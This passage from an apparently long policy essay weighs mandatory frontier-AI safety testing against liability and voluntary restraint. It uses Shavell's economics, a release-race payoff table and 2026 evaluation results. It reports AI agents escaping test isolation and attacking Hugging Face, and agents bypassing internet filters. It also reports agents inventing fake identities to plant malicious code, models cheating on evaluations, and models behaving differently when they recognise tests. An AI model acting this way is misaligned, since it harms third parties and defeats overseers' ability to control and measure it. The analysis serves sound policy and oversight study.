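The most important one is how likely the disaster is without the rule, because a rule can't remove more risk than there is:

| Yearly chance of the disaster without the rule | Share of that risk the rule must remove to break even |
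|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 0.1% | Can't break even |

Two people can agree completely about how well evaluations work and still vote differently because they estimate the risk differently. At this price, someone who puts the yearly risk at 5% can support a fairly poor test, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject even a perfect one.

#### How each side would change the numbers

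Opponents would say that $2 billion leaves out the benefits people lose when models arrive late, the kind of loss the drug studies tried to measure. If delay cost another $20 billion a year, the break-even reduction would rise to 2.5 percentage points. They would also say the estimated cost of a misfire is too low, since a bad rule could last for decades. Some would add that a misfire could make the disaster itself more likely, for instance by distracting the best safety researchers. If a misfire raised the yearly probability of disaster by one percentage point, a 30% chance of misfiring would add 0.3 points to the risk. The rule would have to offset that increase before its benefits could begin to cover its costs.

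Supporters would answer that only a handful of companies would have to run the tests, and that most of them already run some. They would write a deadline for government testers and an expiry date into the rule, which would limit the damage if it worked badly. They might also think $1 trillion is too low. If a cyberattack did $5 trillion in damage, as in Hyperdimensional's scenario, the rule would need to lower the yearly probability of such an attack by only 0.1 percentage points. None of these figures includes deaths.

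The size of the loss can also weaken the case for regulation. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. A rule that costs $5 billion a year couldn't pay for itself by preventing one $1 billion incident a year. It would have to prevent much larger disasters, or many smaller ones, to justify its cost.

#### Why small probabilities make the sum fragile

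Nobody can directly measure a difference of half a percentage point in the yearly chance of something that has never happened. Suppose the true risk is 1% a year and a rule cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of a century with no disaster would be 37% without the rule (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 61% with it (0.995¹⁰⁰). So even after 100 years without a disaster, we couldn't tell whether the rule had worked, and AI models become obsolete far sooner. The estimate has to come from indirect evidence, such as tests, near misses and expert judgement, and an error of a factor of two can reverse the answer.

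People can also get the result they want by assuming a bigger disaster. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, the same rule breaks even by lowering the yearly probability of disaster by one in 200,000, and hardly anyone could prove that it wouldn't. An opponent can likewise assume that the testing agency grows into a permanent dictatorship. Once both sides assume an enormous loss, the result depends on which tiny probability each finds easier to believe.

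This is a good reason to care more about a rule's cost than about the precise size of the disaster. If a narrower rule had an expected cost of $100 million a year, it would need to lower the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by only 0.01 percentage points to break even. People with very different estimates of the danger could agree to such a rule, though they would still need some evidence that it lowered the danger at all.

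### What each version commits people to

The absolute principle is coherent if its holder accepts one of the extra premises it needs. He must then oppose a testing law even if he is certain it would prevent a catastrophe. He should also oppose rules that keep dangerous drivers off the road, or explain why AI developers have a stronger right to impose risk than drivers do. Arguments about China, compliance costs and the quality of evaluations can't be his real reasons, because he would oppose the law whatever the facts were.

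The presumption is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify opposing every AI law in advance. Someone who holds it has to say roughly what evidence would justify a law, and then support a law that meets that standard. If he demands proof that a disaster will happen, his presumption becomes much more like the principle. He also has to apply the same standard to laws he likes, such as one that gives developers immunity from lawsuits.

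Opposing AI regulation by default is a reasonable rule of thumb that saves time on hundreds of bad bills. People who follow it should decide what would justify an exception before they see who is asking for one. They also can't use the rule as evidence about a bill they have already examined. The belief that most regulation misfires is a good reason for initial suspicion, but it isn't a further reason to oppose a bill that passes their own test for an exception.

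It is incoherent to switch between the presumption and the principle whenever it is convenient. Someone might cite the harm done by slow drug approvals, which is evidence for a presumption, and then reject a cheap 30-day test without looking at its costs, which only the principle would justify. Willems draws a related distinction between "not yet" and "never". People who say "not yet" should be able to say what they are waiting for, and if the danger is a catastrophe, they can't reasonably wait for it to happen.

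## Whether liability and voluntary testing are enough

Developers already have some reason to run good tests and act on the results, because injured people may sue them and a disaster would drive away customers and staff. Opponents of new rules think these pressures are enough, at least when combined with the companies' own sense of responsibility.

### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and rules

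Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when a society should leave a danger to the courts and when it should make safety rules. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984, found that the answer depends on four things:

- whether private parties or officials know more about the risk
- whether whoever causes the harm could pay for all of it
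- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

He thought liability suited the typical accident between private parties, and regulation suited many hazards to health and the environment.

Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that an official who can't tell the more dangerous firms from the less dangerous ones sets a single standard to suit the average. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the riskier ones too little. Under liability, each firm can match its precautions to the danger it knows about.

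This objection is a good one against a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard, but it is weaker against a duty to test, because developers find out what their models can do by testing them. Officials may also know things that developers don't, such as secret information about nuclear weapons, which is part of Gottheimer's argument for government testers. Shavell extends his model to cover such gaps in firms' knowledge and finds that a rule can help when firms underestimate the danger.

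Liability also seems cheaper to administer than mandatory testing. Courts spend nothing until somebody has been hurt, whereas an agency has to examine harmless models along with dangerous ones. Shavell (2005), in his survey *Liability for Accidents*, notes that this advantage may be large when harm is unlikely. But it is probably modest for frontier AI, since so few companies build the models. If a cyberattack injured millions of people, their lawsuits could easily cost more than many years of testing.

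The case for regulation is stronger when those responsible for harm may escape a lawsuit. Shavell's standard examples are untraceable pollution and harm spread thinly over many victims. After a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which AI model the attackers used, particularly if it was an open model running on the attackers' own computers. Even if investigators identify the model, a court may hold only the attackers responsible, and they almost certainly can't pay for billions of dollars of damage.

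One remedy is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm caused by another because it has some control over that other party. A large contractor, for instance, may be liable for harm caused by a small subcontractor. A developer can monitor people who use a model on the developer's servers and cut off their access, but it has almost no control over people who have downloaded the weights.

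### A harm larger than the company

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes a hypothetical electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident there could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can't lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, or build a reasonable one and spend too little on safety.

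Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants to keep this total as low as possible:

x + p(x)h

If the firm has assets y, and victims sue successfully with probability q, the firm instead tries to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets.

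Take Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack from Hyperdimensional again, with a developer worth $800 billion. Suppose that a precaution would cost the developer $3 billion and cut the probability of this attack from 1% to 0.8%. Suppose also that the developer would certainly lose in court. The expected savings are:

- For society: 0.002 × $5,000 billion = $10 billion
- For the developer: 0.002 × $800 billion = $1.6 billion

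The precaution would bring society benefits worth more than three times its cost, but the developer would lose $1.4 billion by taking it, so the developer declines. The developer has only 16% of the incentive it should have. If it thought victims had an even chance of winning, that would fall to 8%.

Ball goes too far in concluding that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so is costly. Their owners stand to lose the whole company, so they would pay for this precaution if it cost less than $1.6 billion.

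Testing should be much cheaper than that. Scott Alexander guesses that it would cost less than 1% as much as training. If he is right, testing a model that cost $10 billion to train would cost under $100 million. A $100 million test would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of the disaster by 0.0125 percentage points ($0.1 billion ÷ $800 billion). The judgment-proof problem therefore doesn't show that a very large company would refuse to test.

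The problem is worse after the test. Suppose the evaluators find a dangerous ability, and fixing it would delay the model by six months and cost $3 billion in lost sales. If the fix reduces the risk by the same 0.2 percentage points, the developer has the same incentive as in the original example and releases the model anyway. Liability can therefore be strong enough to make a company look for a danger but too weak to make it act on what it finds. A law that only required testing wouldn't solve this, though publishing the results might embarrass the company into waiting.

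Because a company can't lose more than it owns, liability also gives it no reason to make an enormous disaster smaller. If there is a 1% chance of an attack, reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion saves society an expected $30 billion but saves the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Most harms are much smaller than this. A company worth $800 billion could easily pay for $1 billion in property damage, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. But a start-up worth $2 billion would save only $4 million in expectation by taking the precaution in the example, so it might skip even a fairly cheap test. Most of the proposed laws put their lightest duties on small developers, which makes sense only while dangerous models remain too expensive for them to build.

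### Negligence gives a different answer

So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell's survey describes negligence as the dominant rule in practice. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

This changes the example. Suppose everybody knows that a court would regard the $3 billion precaution as reasonable care. A developer that takes it owes nothing if the attack happens. A developer that skips it has a 1% chance of losing $800 billion, an expected loss of $8 billion, so taking the precaution is now cheaper. Any developer worth more than $300 billion would take it, since 1% of $300 billion is $3 billion.

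Supporters of regulation can best answer that this result holds only if courts know what reasonable care is and developers know what the courts will decide. Neither is true of frontier AI today. Shavell finds that a little uncertainty about the standard can make firms take too much care, to be on the safe side. But if the standard is very uncertain, a developer can't count on $3 billion of precautions to protect it in court, and its incentive becomes much more like the one under strict liability. A required test could help by giving courts a standard to work with.

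Negligence law also has a gap that better standards wouldn't close. Even after the developer takes the precaution, there is still a 0.8% chance of $5 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $40 billion, and the developer pays none of it. Unless a court would consider the release itself careless, companies therefore have an incentive to take precautions and release some dangerous models that they shouldn't release at all.

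### Insurance, larger damages and taxes

If a company can't pay for a disaster, one solution is to require it to buy insurance, because it wouldn't buy enough by choice. A fair premium for $5 trillion of cover against a 1% risk would be $50 billion. Without insurance, the developer's own expected loss is only $8 billion, so 84% of the premium would cover losses that other people would otherwise bear.

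Compulsory insurance can work if the insurer sees what precautions the developer takes and adjusts the premium. In the example, the $3 billion precaution would cut the fair premium from $50 billion to $40 billion, so the developer would take it. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that if the insurer can't see the precautions, compulsory cover weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident. A law requiring insurance might therefore need to require tests too.

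No insurer could pay $5 trillion, so the insurer would be judgment-proof as well. Compulsory cover of a few billion dollars is much more realistic. It would do little about the worst disasters, but it could make small developers take large but less extreme harms seriously. Shavell warns that such financial requirements can also keep out firms with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

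Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, are meant for cases where a firm might escape payment. If a firm escapes three times out of four, a court can restore the right incentive by charging four times the damage when it does have to pay. In general the multiplier is 1/q, where q is the probability that the firm has to pay. But a company that can pay only $0.8 trillion loses the same amount whether the bill is $5 trillion or $20 trillion.

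Courts could instead award large punitive damages after small accidents that nearly became disasters, while the company can still pay them. A developer whose agent did $100 million of damage, but could easily have shut down a national power grid, might owe several billion. But a judge would have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that never happened. Even regulators, who have staff to work on such estimates, struggle with them.

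A tax equal to the expected harm would work even if the company wouldn't survive the disaster. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 creates a 1% risk of $1 million in damage. It couldn't pay for the damage, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. The developer in the AI example would owe $50 billion, or $40 billion if it took the precaution. To set the tax, the government would need to know the probability of disaster with and without the precaution, which nobody knows.

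#### Combining tests with liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model regulation when the harm an algorithm may do to outsiders is highly uncertain. In their January 2024 revision, neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough by itself. But if testing is cheap, requiring it and making developers liable comes close to the best possible result, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. Kellogg Insight's summary for general readers, *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI*, adds that simply banning risky applications is also unlikely to work well.

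Liability and voluntary testing plausibly help each other. Testing reveals dangers that a developer might have missed, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to care about them.

The paper's conclusion has since changed. In another version, Guerreiro and colleagues emphasise how hard it would be to apply corrective taxes when developers have limited liability or disagree about the risks. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy. The first stage determines whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or should begin with a limited trial. The second uses the trial's results to determine whether to release or withdraw it. This is much closer to approval regulation than to a simple duty to test. Supporters of a narrow testing law can cite the earlier version, but they should admit that the same economists now favour something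 stronger.

Shavell's own model gives more stable support to combining a rule with liability. If companies would pay for much but not all of the harm they cause, the combination usually works better than either alone. The rule can also be milder than it would have to be without lawsuits, because the firms that pose the greatest risks will do more than it requires. If companies would hardly ever pay, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the rule.

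By this reasoning, a light testing requirement works better alongside liability than in place of it. That counts against Ball's proposal to exempt certified developers from lawsuits, which is easiest to justify if courts would rarely make developers pay for misuse anyway.

### Sacks's challenge to the leading labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told them to go ahead. In a post on 13 September, he wrote that the two companies had a duopoly on the most advanced AI, that they were "the ones setting" the frontier, and that they could slow down whenever they wanted (Townhall, 2026).

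Sacks argued that AI companies also had selfish reasons to be careful. They face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and customers don't want models that act unpredictably or without authorisation. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, he thought it was good business to give up some raw power for reliability. He saw no need for an approval process that would override product liability or for a suspension of antitrust law. He suspected that the companies wanted both for their own benefit.

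Sacks is right that no law forces either company to release a dangerous model. He also makes a good point that better control is part of what developers sell, since a bank that uses an AI agent to manage its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions. But customers give developers less reason to limit abilities that don't affect the customers themselves. The bank has little reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

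The usual reply to Sacks is that a company which slows down alone loses business to one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay would save each of two labs $1.6 billion in expected liability. A lab that delayed alone would lose $4 billion in sales, and its competitor would gain $3 billion. If both delayed, each would lose only $1 billion in sales. A lab's net gain or loss would then be:

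| | Competitor delays | Competitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab delays** | +$0.6 billion | −$2.4 billion |
| **Lab releases** | +$3 billion | $0 |

Each lab does better by releasing, whatever its competitor does. So both release and gain nothing, although each would have been $0.6 billion better off if both had waited. A rule delaying both releases, or an agreement each lab could trust, would solve this.

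Sacks told them to make that agreement. But a deal between a market's two leading firms to hold back their products is risky under antitrust law. Ball warns in a 2025 paper that even sharing safety information directly could get frontier developers into antitrust trouble, and suggests that they share it through a government or private body instead. Sacks gives no reason to dismiss this risk, although a narrow safety agreement might well survive in court.

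The strength of the competitive pressure depends on the figures. If a delay cost $1 billion in sales even when the competitor released, liability of $1.6 billion would be enough to make each lab wait. Sacks also notes that the companies claim a growing lead over everyone else, which should reduce the sales they lose by waiting. But they still have to worry about each other. Townhall's article calls AI one of the most competitive industries in America. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's duopoly, but it helps explain why neither company wants to slow down first.

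### What companies have done without a mandate

Events in 2026 give Sacks some support. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, for models OpenAI was preparing to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

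OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

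OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best example for opponents of a mandate, because OpenAI gave up a major product launch over its own test results when no American law required it to run the tests or withhold the model.

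The pauses in training are weaker evidence, because they came after agents had already escaped their limits. They show that OpenAI was willing to delay its work to fix a known problem, but not that its earlier precautions were adequate. Members of Congress were writing bills to require testing at the time, so OpenAI may have acted partly to prevent a law. If so, the threat of regulation produced some of the caution that Sacks credits to liability and the market.

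#### Promises that companies changed or didn't document

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what the table above predicts. A developer that took safety seriously enough to promise a pause decided it couldn't keep that promise while others went ahead.

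Anthropic's policy change shows that a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise just when competition makes it hard to keep. A company can't rewrite a statute on its own, though it can lobby Congress to change it. The policy change doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped caring about safety, because the company made it openly and has since held back models and paused risky training.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a wider set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments, including testing their models internally and externally before release, and more companies joined later. The researchers used a detailed scoring guide based on these commitments to grade 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only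 a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The companies may have behaved better than these scores suggest. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets no credit, and there are good reasons for keeping some security measures secret. The 16 companies also included firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which don't compete to build the most capable models, so the average is a poor measure of the leading labs. The scores do show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word. That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on reputation, because customers and investors can't punish a broken promise they don't know about.

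AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as saying that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do. Her institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. The growing difficulty of oversight is a good reason to doubt what President Trump calls "self-policing", but outside auditors will face the same difficulty.

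#### How far the record goes

A few cases from one year can't show how often companies hold back dangerous models. Outsiders hear about some of the models that companies withhold, but they are much less likely to hear about a bad test result that managers explained away, or a test that nobody ran because the launch date was too close. The public record could therefore make voluntary restraint look better than it is. It could also leave out problems that developers fixed without announcing them.

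The record shows that leading companies will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. It is much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it were short of money, had fallen behind, or didn't believe in the danger, and a mandate matters most for developers like that. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra while still selling GPT-6 Astra, but a company with only one competitive model would find the same decision much harder.

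A testing law would also leave some of these failures unaddressed. It would require reluctant developers to test, and it could give outsiders the records that were missing when companies were scored on the White House commitments. But Anthropic abandoned a promise to pause, and a law that required only tests wouldn't restore that promise. Congress would have to give somebody the power to stop a model, as the FRONTIER Act would, or trust that a published test result would put enough pressure on the company to stop voluntarily.

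## Whether safety evaluations tell enough to be worth requiring

A published test result can put pressure on a developer only if the test showed something true about the model. Evaluators learned a lot in 2026, mostly about hacking, but some of their tests led to attacks on real organisations.

### What evaluators found in 2026

UK AISI builds simulated company networks to measure how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human about 20 hours. In April, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting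 off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But the newer version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one couldn't, so the improvement was probably real.

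UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. It had three separately administered sections and strong security controls, and its builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they predicted no model released in 2026 would crack it. On 1 December, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had cracked it.

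| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
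| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

In the December test, a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than UK AISI had intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models ran without their usual safeguards and that no security team was responding to intrusions. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Still, the newer models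 were clearly much better at this kind of attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time on Zero Energy.

In all these tests, evaluators told the model to attack. In September, UK AISI published a test that instead measured how often a model attacked targets that nobody had authorised it to touch. It ran entirely in simulation, again without the developer's filters against hacking. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

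These figures depend partly on the instructions. When UK AISI stated more clearly which systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed such attacks, but only occasionally, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

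OpenAI's own tests were much more reassuring. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming work and worse in a hacking exercise. But if a law let the developer choose the only test, the public might learn only the favourable result.

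### How much depends on the test

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had trouble even measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. But Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it scored these attempts:

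| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

If a law had set its danger threshold at 50 hours, Sol would have fallen below it by the first method and above it by the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI to conclude that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but it is an expert's judgement, which a regulator couldn't reach just by checking a score against a threshold. UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so the problem isn't confined to METR's tasks or to one model.

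The result also depends on how much computing a model may use, which UK AISI measures in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. UK AISI also treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum. A criminal with more money or better tools might get further than the testers did.

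A successful attack in testing proves that the model can carry it out under those conditions, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, the result would apply only to the network and tools they tested, so a pass wouldn't rule out danger.

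Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which UK AISI treats as a key problem for evaluations. Evaluators could then underestimate the danger, or overestimate it if a model attacked only because it thought the targets were imaginary. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehave less, METR will have to ask whether they have improved or learned to hide their misbehaviour. It doesn't think ordinary pre-release tests can answer that, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

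### Attacks that started in tests

The best-known AI incident of 2026 began in an OpenAI cyber evaluation. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

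Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations, and later added a fourth incident. Anthropic says one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without their usual safeguards.

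UK AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

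UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and hadn't told them what else they could or couldn't use it for. Mistakes in some of the task instructions also made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour and later found no evidence of real-world harm.

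Opponents of a mandate can now cite these incidents to argue that a testing law would increase the demand for dangerous experiments, and that some of the new evaluators would be less experienced than OpenAI and UK AISI, which both lost control of their own experiments. Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves, since they may have access to models without safeguards. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

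But the accidents happened in tests that the developers and UK AISI were already running without a mandate. Their mistakes were mostly ordinary, such as leaving a connection open and unmonitored. A law could require evaluators to isolate the model and monitor it during tests. UK AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off and still got a clear result. Cutting off internet access makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers can download whatever they need, but the loss seems well worth it.

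The incidents also improved later testing. UK AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess GPT-6 Astra, whose simulated attacks used the same kind of fake identities as the real attack in July. It acknowledges that evaluators must also find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Hugging Face's attackers came from inside a developer's own systems, so a test just before public release could have come too late. METR had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents the companies used internally plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human knowing.

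### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Some of these problems are worse for approval regulation than for a simple duty to test. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identified what has made approval possible for drugs and asked whether frontier AI is similar enough. A regulator needs a clearly defined product, a way to measure its risks, knowledge of what companies are doing, and the power to stop them from evading the rules.

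Frontier AI does badly on this condition. Doctors can combine results from thousands of patients who take a drug because they all take the same molecule. AI developers, however, change their models almost weekly, as Ball noted, and new tools can also alter a model's risks. Mythos Preview went from 3 successes to 6 on The Last Ones without a new release. A failed drug also does little harm if nobody takes it, whereas thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developer can run it internally. A regulator might therefore have to approve training as well as release.

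Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and a trial can estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign such probabilities to disasters from AI, some of which nobody has imagined. They compare AI testing to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Among the risks from frontier AI, hacking comes closest to being measurable in this way, because an attack on a simulated network clearly succeeds or fails. But even a 12-out-of-12 result doesn't show how many criminals will try the attack or how much damage it would do. Evaluators have much less to measure when the risk is loss of human control.

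The regulator must also be able to see whether companies have done the tests. Drug trials take place in hospitals, with registered protocols and outside scientists, whereas an AI developer can test a model in private and may not document a bad result. Supervision also takes a lot of people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI has a budget of about $15 million. Even the FDA struggles with follow-up. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further. Regulators can't currently verify testing of frontier AI, but more money and a legal right to inspect records would help a lot.

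The evidence on the last condition, enforceable rules, is more mixed. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators would probably notice an unreported attempt. Supervision is also easier because few companies can afford the training. But an American agency can't stop a foreign developer from releasing its model's weights. In one comparison, UK AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, an American ban on a dangerous model might keep its abilities from the public for only about half a year. This weakens the case for approval more than the case for testing, because half a year's warning from tests would still help anyone with a network to protect.

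Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI, but they don't call it impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect products already on sale and remove them. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after scientific methods had improved. A future AI regulator might similarly learn what to measure from lighter rules. They acknowledge that if regulation develops slowly, the worst disaster could happen first.

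Their account of drugs also suggests that required testing would work less well without an approval process. Companies test drugs properly largely because the regulator can refuse them. They run more experiments because the regulator sets a higher standard than they would set themselves, and they behave well because they will soon need approval for the next drug. A law that required tests but gave no one a veto would lack this pressure. It would have to rely on audits and fines, and companies could more easily satisfy it with a weak test.

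### False assurance

Lyons's fear that a government certificate would give people false confidence is reasonable, but it depends on what they do after a model passes.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous enough to cause a disaster, and that a test catches 70 of them, which developers then withhold. Ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring users, prevent three-quarters of the disasters that the dangerous models would otherwise cause. The number of disasters would then be:

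- With safeguards but no test: 100 × 0.25 = 25
- With safeguards and the test: 30 × 0.25 = 7.5
- With the test, if developers drop the safeguards whenever a model passes: 30

These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly good test could do more harm than no test. If developers dropped their safeguards because a model passed, the test would have to catch more than 75% of dangerous models to make up for their loss. If developers kept the safeguards, even a poor test would help, as long as it didn't cost too much or raise too many false alarms.

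In 2026, bad results mostly led people to take more care. OpenAI concluded from its tests that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber ability, and its policy then called for safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. The NCSC used the December results to warn British organisations. It is harder to know how people respond to reassuring results, because they don't announce that they have become less worried.

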